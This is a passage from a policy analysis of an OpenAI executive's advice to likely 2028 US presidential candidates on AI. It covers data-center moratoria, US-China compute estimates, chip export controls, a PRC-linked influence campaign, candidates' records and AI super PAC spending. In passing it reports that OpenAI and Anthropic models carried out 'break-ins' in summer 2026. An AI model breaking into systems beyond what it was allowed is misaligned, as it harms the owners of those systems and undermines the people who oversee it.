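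Proposals to halt data centers on federal land would affect even fewer projects. Common Dreams reports that companies have proposed at least 17 data center campuses on public land in six western states. A coalition of 115 groups wants the administration to stop them until it has decided whether the law allows data centers on public land.

### How long a halt would have to last

The best argument for Lehane's position, made in the Freedom Bunker column, is that the rate of building matters more than the amount already built. The growth figures support it. Epoch AI estimates that the compute in newly sold AI chips is doubling every nine months worldwide. If total compute grows at that rate, about five-sixths of the compute in use two years from now hasn't been built yet. A country that stopped building would keep its old data centers, but their share of the world's compute would soon be small.

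A rough calculation shows how quickly a halt could erode the US lead. Suppose the United States has 72 units of compute and China has 10, in line with their shares since 2022. If the United States stops adding compute while China's doubles every nine months, China will have 10 × 2^(*t*/9) units after *t* months.

| Length of US halt | US compute | Chinese compute | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
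| None | 72 | 10 | 7.2 to 1 |
| 6 months | 72 | 16 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 12 months | 72 | 25 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 24 months | 72 | 63 | 1.1 to 1 |

China would catch up with the United States in compute about 26 months into a halt. After six months, the period in Lehane's scenario, the United States would still have more than four times as much compute as China.

The lead in models would probably shrink more slowly. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, gives a lead of 13 months without distillation and 6.5 months with it. Each doubling therefore accounts for about 1.6 months of the actual 6.5-month lead. A six-month halt would let China gain two-thirds of a doubling, which would shorten the lead by about one month. A two-year halt would shorten it by more than four months. This assumes that the lead changes steadily with compute, which is uncertain, and that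 both countries' algorithms keep improving at the same pace.

The calculation probably overstates how fast China's compute would grow, because China can't easily get enough chips to double it every nine months. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If it had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

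Building data centers quickly does little to solve this problem. The Freedom Bunker column expects China's data center capacity to grow from 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to more than 60 by 2030, but gigawatts measure electricity, not compute. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the compute of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site's power will roughly double by early 2028 while its compute grows by about three-quarters. Outsiders also know little about China's other plans. The Federal Reserve (2026) had too little information to include China in its chart of planned AI computing clusters.

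Lehane is therefore wrong about a six-month halt but has a point about one that lasts for years. The Sanders bill has no end date, so its halt could last that long. A candidate who wants time to write better rules could avoid most of the risk by proposing a moratorium that expires after a fixed period unless Congress renews it.

### Chip controls and rented compute

A president could also change the balance by deciding which chips China may buy. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Trump administration approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, mainly to large technology companies, according to the Russian report *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026). None of the chips had shipped by May 11, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200, the Nvidia model covered by the approvals.

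An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so these licenses covered roughly as much compute as Huawei will produce in all of 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. A candidate who opposes a moratorium to protect the US lead over China but supports such sales would be giving away part of that lead.

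Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that export controls force Nvidia to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei. Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that Nvidia's shipments in China fell by 44% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose to 572,000 chips. Huang is right that the controls help Huawei find customers, but Huawei's main problem is making enough good chips, and having more customers won't quickly get it better memory chips.

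Until November, Chinese companies could also use chips they weren't allowed to buy. Epoch AI noted that, as of April, US rules generally let them rent computing power from data centers outside China. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, there was no limit on how much each customer could rent, even on Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses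 all access to this computing power.

That wouldn't double China's overall lag. If a lab is six months behind when it releases a model and releases its next one six months later, it is about a year behind just before the new release. If the next model takes a year, the lag reaches about 18 months. Other Chinese labs may depend less on rented chips, and some data centers may get licenses. The next president could also loosen or tighten the rule without a new law.

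Anthropic argues that democracies already have a strong lead and mostly need to avoid squandering it. Anthropic gains from tighter controls on its Chinese competitors, just as OpenAI gains from more construction. Still, the figures support Anthropic's view that access to chips is China's main weakness. A candidate could combine strict chip controls with a short moratorium on data centers and still leave the United States well ahead in compute.

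### Chinese posts about electricity bills

Lehane attributes some complaints about electricity bills to likely influence operations by the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI had described one such campaign in June in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, which is a less direct connection to the party than Lehane implies.

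The users wrote their prompts in Chinese and posed as Americans. For example, they asked ChatGPT for comic strips based on a regional newspaper's reporting about rising prices in a grid operator's capacity auction. X accounts that OpenAI thinks were probably fake posted the results with links to real news stories. The campaign opposed data centers, but one of its hashtags was #datacentersuccess.

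Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the campaign. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the campaign's own activity, though it didn't publish view counts. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also concluded that the campaign didn't appear to have been effective.

Researchers outside OpenAI have found little more. Darren Linvill, who helps lead a center at Clemson University that tracks foreign influence campaigns, told NPR, "We haven't found much." The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quotes him in *OpenAI’s China-linked ChatGPT accounts claim lacks evidence*, which also quotes Chinese experts who call OpenAI's claim baseless. "Baseless" is too strong, since OpenAI published screenshots and a detailed account of what the users did. But a campaign with almost no audience can't explain the rise in opposition to data centers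 during 2026.

We also can't judge from the campaign whether data centers raise bills. People running influence operations often use true stories because they are more convincing, and these users chose a real complaint about capacity auctions. The complaint is largely true in PJM's territory, so a candidate who dismissed it as Chinese propaganda would be denying an increase that many voters in Pennsylvania and Ohio have seen on their own bills.

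### The comparison with the Iraq vote

In October 2002, Congress authorized President George W. Bush to use force against Iraq. Most Democratic senators voted for it, including John Kerry, Hillary Clinton and Joe Biden. US forces invaded five months later and never found the stockpiles of banned weapons that Bush had cited as his main reason for war. The war lasted for years and became very unpopular.

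The vote was a serious burden, especially during the war, but it didn't end careers. It hurt Clinton badly in 2008, when she narrowly lost the nomination to Barack Obama, who had opposed the war from the start. But of the first four Democrats nominated for president after the vote, three had voted for the war: Kerry in 2004, Clinton in 2016, and Biden, who won the presidency, in 2020.

Lehane's comparison has some merit. Some Democrats supported the war partly because they feared losing votes if they opposed it, and a candidate might back a moratorium today for the same reason. In both cases, a popular position could look like a bad mistake a few years later.

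The consequences are very different, though. The 2002 vote gave a president the power to start a war that nobody could undo, and about 4,500 American troops died in it. A raised hand gives no one any power, and Congress could repeal a moratorium. Voters could also see the harm the war did, but they might not notice if Chinese models became slightly better than American ones, let alone agree on who was to blame.

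Critics can also use the comparison against Lehane. In 2002, Democrats mistakenly trusted an exaggerated warning about a foreign threat from people who already wanted to invade Iraq. Lehane is also warning Democrats about a foreign threat, and he represents a company that already wants to build data centers. His warning could still be correct, but Iraq is a reason to check the evidence before accepting it.

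Kamala Harris's pledge on fracking is a closer parallel. During the 2020 primary campaign she said she favored a ban on this method of drilling for oil and gas, but she dropped the idea when she became Biden's running mate. Trump's campaign still used it against her in 2024 in Pennsylvania, a major gas producer, and she lost the state. Nobody can show that the pledge decided the result, but a moratorium pledge could realistically hurt a candidate in the same way, because opponents could quote it for years in places that had come to depend on the industry. But data centers were so unpopular in the 2026 battlegrounds that a moratorium pledge might win more votes than it lost.

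### Whether the race is the danger

Lehane's question assumes that the United States should try to win. Many people who want AI development to slow down think the race itself is the danger, because it gives each side a reason to take risks. Suppose a US lab thinks its new model needs three more months of safety testing, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind. If the US lab waits, it loses its lead. The Chinese lab faces the same choice, so both may release models they don't fully understand, even though both would be safer if they waited.

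Some industry leaders say they would accept a shared slowdown. The findings in Sanders's bill cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei, who said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. These promises are easy to make while no agreement to slow down exists, but they suggest that the companies are moving so fast partly because they fear their rivals.

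The usual reply is that a lead gives developers time to be cautious. With a lead of 6.5 months, US developers could spend up to about six months on safety work before a Chinese lab caught up. This argument holds only if they use the time that way. OpenAI did so when it paused in September, but developers have more often used a lead to start on the next model.

Lehane's own program has the same difficulty. He wants speed limits on frontier models, and a limit that binds only US companies would reduce their lead just as a shortage of compute would. If he thinks the country can accept safety limits, he must also think it can accept losing some of its lead. He would then disagree with supporters of a short moratorium only about which kind of delay is worthwhile, and he could reasonably argue that delaying a dangerous model improves safety more than delaying a data center.

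An agreement with China could limit how much of its lead the United States would lose, and the two governments have begun to talk. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reports that after a summit that month, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. It also reports that China, in its account, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

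Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). So far, the talks have produced a way to communicate after something goes wrong, but no published limit on what either country may build.

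Data centers would be one of the easier things to limit by treaty because they are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimated the power and compute of Huawei's Horinger site partly from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and governments have better satellites. Inspectors would find it much harder to count smuggled chips or check which algorithms a lab was using.

The two countries would find it harder to agree on how much compute each could have. If both stopped building today, the United States would keep about seven times as much compute as China, which China would be unlikely to accept. If both accepted the same ceiling, the United States would have to give up most of its advantage. The two governments might find it easier to agree on safety tests that every powerful model must pass, wherever its developer is based. A US-only moratorium might show good faith, but it would give away one of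 the main things a president could offer in return for Chinese limits.

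## How have likely presidential candidates answered so far?

No major-party politician seems to have formally entered the 2028 race by early December 2026. *2028 Presidential Candidates* (2026), from 2028 Tracker, was following 42 possible contenders in October, and only a few minor ones had filed with the Federal Election Commission. It listed Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, governors Gavin Newsom and Josh Shapiro, and former vice president Kamala Harris among the most likely Democrats, and Vice President JD Vance as the early Republican front-runner. On November 20, Griffiths's *5 Potential 2028 Presidential Candidates Who Could Jump Into the Race* (2026) named five people who might still announce before the new year. *Ted Cruz Launches 2028 Campaign* (2026), a post on the blog Outside the Beltway, described Senator Cruz as running "unofficially, but unmistakably".

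Their answers to Lehane's questions therefore come mostly from their work in other jobs. The table covers eight possible candidates with fairly specific records. A dash means the person seems to have offered no specific measure, though a minor bill or an interview is easy to miss.

| | Safety and control | Taxes | Children and jobs | Affordability | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom | Signed SB 53 and later AI bills | Wants families to own AI shares | Signed SB 243 on companions; vetoed a stricter bill | – | – |
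| Pritzker | Signed SB 315 | – | – | Proposed pausing data-center tax breaks | – |
| Shapiro | Says slowing advanced AI may be necessary | – | Proposed age checks for companions | Won a cap on PJM's capacity price | – |
| Kelly | Called for legislation | Would tax leading AI companies | Would fund training and unemployment benefits | – | – |
| Murphy | Called for a regulatory system | – | Cosponsored the GUARD Act | – | – |
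| Khanna | Cosponsored the superintelligence ban | – | – | Introduced a data-center resolution | – |
| Ocasio-Cortez | Cosponsored the superintelligence ban | Moratorium bill requires wealth-sharing but sets no tax | Moratorium bill requires job protection | Moratorium bill requires stable electricity bills | Moratorium bill restricts chip exports |
| DeSantis | Defends state AI rules | – | Proposed parental controls on chatbots | Opposes data centers in Florida | – |

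### Laws, bills and slogans

Governors have the firmest records because they can sign laws. Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier safety law, in September 2025, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, two weeks later. He has also vetoed a stricter bill on each subject. He rejected SB 1047, on frontier safety, in 2024. On the day he signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots posed no foreseeable risk of certain harms. He said the bill might end up barring minors from chatbots altogether.

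JB Pritzker of Illinois signed his state's audit law, SB 315. In February 2026, he also proposed a two-year pause on new tax breaks for data centers. Wes Moore of Maryland, another possible candidate, has so far produced a framework covering workers and the unauthorized use of people's likenesses, a weaker commitment than a signed law.

Shapiro has the most concrete record on household electricity bills. His December 2024 complaint to federal regulators helped limit what residents pay by leading PJM to cap the price of capacity, and PJM has since extended the cap. He has also helped attract new demand for power, welcoming Amazon's 2025 plan to spend $20 billion on data centers in Pennsylvania.

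Members of Congress can be bolder because most of their bills don't pass. Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium bill touches on all five of Lehane's subjects, but mainly as conditions that a later Congress would have to meet. Ro Khanna, whose district is in Silicon Valley, has introduced a data-center resolution instead. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) presents their proposals as competing visions, so the two could split the party's left in a primary.

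Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona differs most clearly from Lehane on taxes. NBC Palm Springs' *Democrats Begin Shaping AI Policies Ahead of 2028 Presidential Race* (2026) reports that Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would tax leading AI companies to pay for training and expanded unemployment benefits. Lehane's reported proposals would also support training, but through tax incentives that the Treasury pays for.

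Votes in Congress are less informative because the best-known one was nearly unanimous. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Kelly and Chris Murphy voted to remove the ban, but so did Cruz, who had championed it until it was clearly going to fail.

Candidates who have only made statements are harder to judge. Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, has called for a "kill switch" and for federal regulation like that of nuclear power or aviation. Taken literally, the comparison implies that AI developers would need the government's approval before releasing a model, as companies do before running a reactor or selling a new airliner. Khanna has called for this explicitly, proposing criminal penalties for companies that release uncertified models. Buttigieg may mean the same, or only that AI should have a regulator.

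### After Jacob Coxon's resignation

In late August 2026, most of these politicians were avoiding the subject of a pause in AI development. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reported that some Democratic strategists feared the issue would catch the party unprepared in 2028.

In a September 8 post on X, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI before joining Anthropic in May, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

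At least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, responded within a day by calling for legislation. They included Pritzker, Kelly, Murphy, Khanna and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. Buttigieg said on NBC that Sunday that AI "of course" threatened humanity. On September 18, Newsom ordered officials to speed up two new AI laws and look into requiring kill switches. Khanna and Ocasio-Cortez cosponsored the bill Sanders and Casar introduced five days later, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator was ready.

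Coxon changed what candidates talked about. Earlier in the year they could discuss AI mainly in terms of electricity bills and jobs, but afterward reporters were asking them about extinction. Policy changed less, since Pritzker had already signed SB 315 in July and Ocasio-Cortez had introduced her moratorium bill in June. Newsom announced that he had signed two AI bills the day after Coxon resigned, but California's legislators must have passed them earlier.

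Coxon's warning also came when politicians were ready to listen. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their models' break-ins in July, and Amodei called for slower development four days after Coxon's post, so it is hard to say how much of the shift Coxon caused. Most of the candidates also stopped short of endorsing a pause. Murphy wanted a system that "allows the research to continue, but in a way that doesn't destroy us".

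Ocasio-Cortez supported strict safety standards but told supporters that the "tech oligarchs themselves" were a bigger threat to humanity than AI robots. The distinction matters for policy because a well-tested model would satisfy someone worried mainly about rogue AI, but not someone worried mainly about the very rich company that controls it.

### After the midterms

Shapiro has moved the furthest since the election, or at least the most visibly. NBC Palm Springs reports that he has become more restrictive on data centers as public opposition has grown, and that he thinks responsible policy could require slowing the most advanced AI until developers can show it is safe. Data centers were a prominent issue in Pennsylvania's midterm campaigns, so he had both electoral and policy reasons to change his position.

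Other Democrats have concentrated on jobs. Ruben Gallego, Arizona's other senator, wants to tax the technology industry to fund a public service jobs program, modeled on the New Deal, for workers displaced by AI. His plan resembles what Roosevelt did much more than Lehane's tax incentives do, but it could be expensive. Employing one million people at $50,000 each, including benefits, would cost $50 billion a year. The largest US cloud companies will invest about 15 times that much in 2026, so the industry could probably afford the tax, but it would oppose paying it.

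Gallego and Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia also used a December hearing on smuggled Nvidia chips to criticize the industry's relationship with Trump. Gallego accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of putting money ahead of national security. This line of criticism lets Democrats discuss competition with China without defending data centers, and they may prefer it to Lehane's advice.

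The midterms have also persuaded campaigners that AI will be an issue in the next primaries. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead a pro-regulation group, told Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, 2026) that AI safety is a litmus test for 2028 that will force politicians in both parties to be critical of technology companies. Carson has an interest in saying so, but Jon Ossoff's victory speech gives his claim some support. Ossoff, a Georgia senator whom some Democrats want to run for president, attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own products could cause human extinction.

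### The Republican split

Trump still supports the AI industry. In late September, he issued an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Superintelligence". Executives he met that month had given more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects associated with him, according to a Public Citizen analysis reported in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*.

Ron DeSantis, Florida's governor, is his most prominent Republican critic on AI among possible candidates. In December 2025, he proposed letting parents see and control their children's chatbot conversations, and protecting residents from paying for data centers' electricity. He also attacked the White House over the possibility that it would block state AI laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*. But days after Coxon resigned, he criticized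 Democrats' plans for AI oversight too, according to *DeSantis Comments on Suggestion of Democrat AI Oversight* (Jacob B., 2026) on the conservative site Twitchy. His view that states should be free to regulate AI is much clearer than his view of what a president should do.

Ron DeSantis's opposition to data centers may be partly preparation for a campaign. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حاكم فلوريدا يخطط لخوض سباق البيت الأبيض مجدداً* relays a Washington Post report that he is preparing to run and has used the issue of AI to distinguish himself from other Republicans. DeSantis called the report fabricated, according to Hindustan Times' *Florida governor Ron DeSantis denies report on 2028 presidential run*.

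Other Florida Republicans have taken similar positions. In June, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman. On the same day, Byron Donalds, whom Trump had endorsed for governor, disagreed with the president about who should regulate AI, according to Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026). Donalds won in November, showing that a Republican can disagree with Trump on this issue and still win a statewide race with his support.

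Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, goes further than DeSantis, and on superintelligence he is closer to Sanders than to Trump. In October 2025, he signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

Vance is in the most awkward position. In his best-known statement on AI, a February 2025 speech in Paris, he said the AI future wouldn't be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and promised policies under which AI would make workers more productive rather than replace them. If he runs, he will have to say whether the break-ins of summer 2026 changed his mind. But as vice president he can't easily criticize the administration's policy, and if he defends it, he gives DeSantis a chance to win over the majority of Republicans, who think AI is developing too quickly.

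Cruz's position is closer to Trump's. In 2025, he introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. But he also supports a public wealth fund, which goes further toward sharing AI's gains than what most Republicans have proposed.

### The money on each side

Leading the Future, an industry-backed super PAC, was created to discourage politicians from regulating AI. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, which has also invested in OpenAI, gave it $50 million.

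The largest group on the other side, Public First, supports stricter rules. Its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million by late September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic too has a commercial interest in the outcome, since a large developer can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than a small competitor.

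The spending and results below for these two groups come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The figures for Guardrails Alliance, which formed to oppose Leading the Future, come from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Those for the Democratic group Tomorrow Together come from Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*.

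| Group | Wants | Midterm spending | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | Stricter rules | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 candidates won |
| Tomorrow Together | New limits on AI and data centers | $6.5 million | Not given |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stricter rules | At least $1.3 million | Both main targets lost |

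Leading the Future's higher success rate (85%, against 59% for Public First) is weak evidence that it changed more votes, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its help. Some of its candidates may also not do what its donors want. The group spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Donalds, who then came out in favor of state AI regulation.

Outspending the other side did not guarantee a win in the contested races. In a Democratic primary in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Then in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, two industry-linked committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She also lost, although a national swing to the Democrats worked against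 her too.

These sums can frighten a House candidate more than a presidential one. Leading the Future spent much of its money on primaries, where ads can introduce a little-known candidate to voters or badly hurt their chances. Voters will already know most of the leading presidential contenders, and Harris's campaign raised more than $1 billion in 2024. But the group plans to spend again in 2028, and a few million dollars in an early primary state could hurt a governor few people there have heard of.

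The industry may also need fewer victories than its opponents. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Even if a pro-regulation group helps elect a president, 41 senators can still block a bill.

Tomorrow Together is trying to influence what Democratic candidates say. After the midterms, it announced an initial $1.1 million for research on how to talk to voters about AI. The research could matter to a presidential campaign as much as a larger donation, because candidates who test their messages on the same voters tend to end up with similar messages. The group could help spread a common Democratic position well before the party has a nominee.

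### OpenAI and Leading the Future

OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded political committee. It described the Brockmans' $25 million gift to Leading the Future as personal, said that no outside political group speaks for OpenAI, and asked people to judge its policy views by its own public words and actions.

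The distinction is reasonable, since employees are entitled to their own politics, but it is less useful to a candidate deciding how to treat Lehane's memo. In 2026, the group was trying to elect opponents of the kind of mandatory rules Lehane now recommends. A candidate who adopted his answer on safety might therefore still face ads that OpenAI's president helped pay for.

OpenAI's own employees seem to have found the connection hard to accept. Brockman told them in the autumn that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and that he and his wife, who had previously pledged another $25 million, had no plans to give more. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the decision to pressure from staff, based on internal messages. The decision reduces the conflict in future, but the group has already spent much of the money.

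OpenAI has backed state laws and asked for mandatory federal rules, while the super PAC wants a federal framework that overrides the states. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, offers a less charitable explanation, arguing that these positions are consistent if the real aim is to decide who writes the rules. A candidate can't tell from Lehane's essay whether that is right, but could ask OpenAI to say publicly which of the super PAC's positions it rejects.

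### No public reply to the memo

No politician seems to have responded publicly to the memo or the essay. The criticism that Jolyen relays came from Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute. The recipients' names are still secret, so reporters can't easily ask them what they thought.

Not answering is the safest choice for most Democrats. Casar has urged the whole party to refuse money from AI billionaires, and a rival could attack a candidate for even a polite reply to OpenAI. Newsom would have to be especially careful, because his former chief of staff, Ann O'Leary, is now OpenAI's vice president of global policy, as Common Dreams notes. But a candidate's silence doesn't show that they have rejected Lehane's ideas, because they can use those ideas without mentioning him.

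Nobody seems to have adopted the phrase "third path" either, though several candidates agree with parts of the position. Murphy wants research to continue under regulation, and Moore says humans must stay in control of AI. Buttigieg asked for a kill switch seven weeks before Politico reported on the memo, so candidates who agree with Lehane on safety didn't necessarily get the idea from him. Data centers are the main obstacle to anyone adopting the whole program. Lehane wants them built quickly under strict AI safety rules, but most of the Democrats who have moved closest to him on safety have moved away from him on data centers.

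Candidates have answered the safety question most often and the China question probably least often. Democrats have talked about keeping chips out of China, but not about whether American developers should accept safety limits that Chinese developers ignore. In the midterms, Republicans' main argument for AI was the race with China, but Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that it "did not resonate at all" where it was most needed. Candidates in both parties therefore have a reason to avoid the subject.

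On affordability, candidates have focused on electricity. They have proposed ways to stop data centers from raising bills, but apparently none has explained how AI would make healthcare or education cheaper, which is most of what Lehane asked. On schools, they have focused more on phones than on AI. Mills and Curi report that phone bans and data centers were the technology topics possible Democratic candidates mentioned most in their messages. Most of the candidates' records don't show whether they want AI in classrooms.
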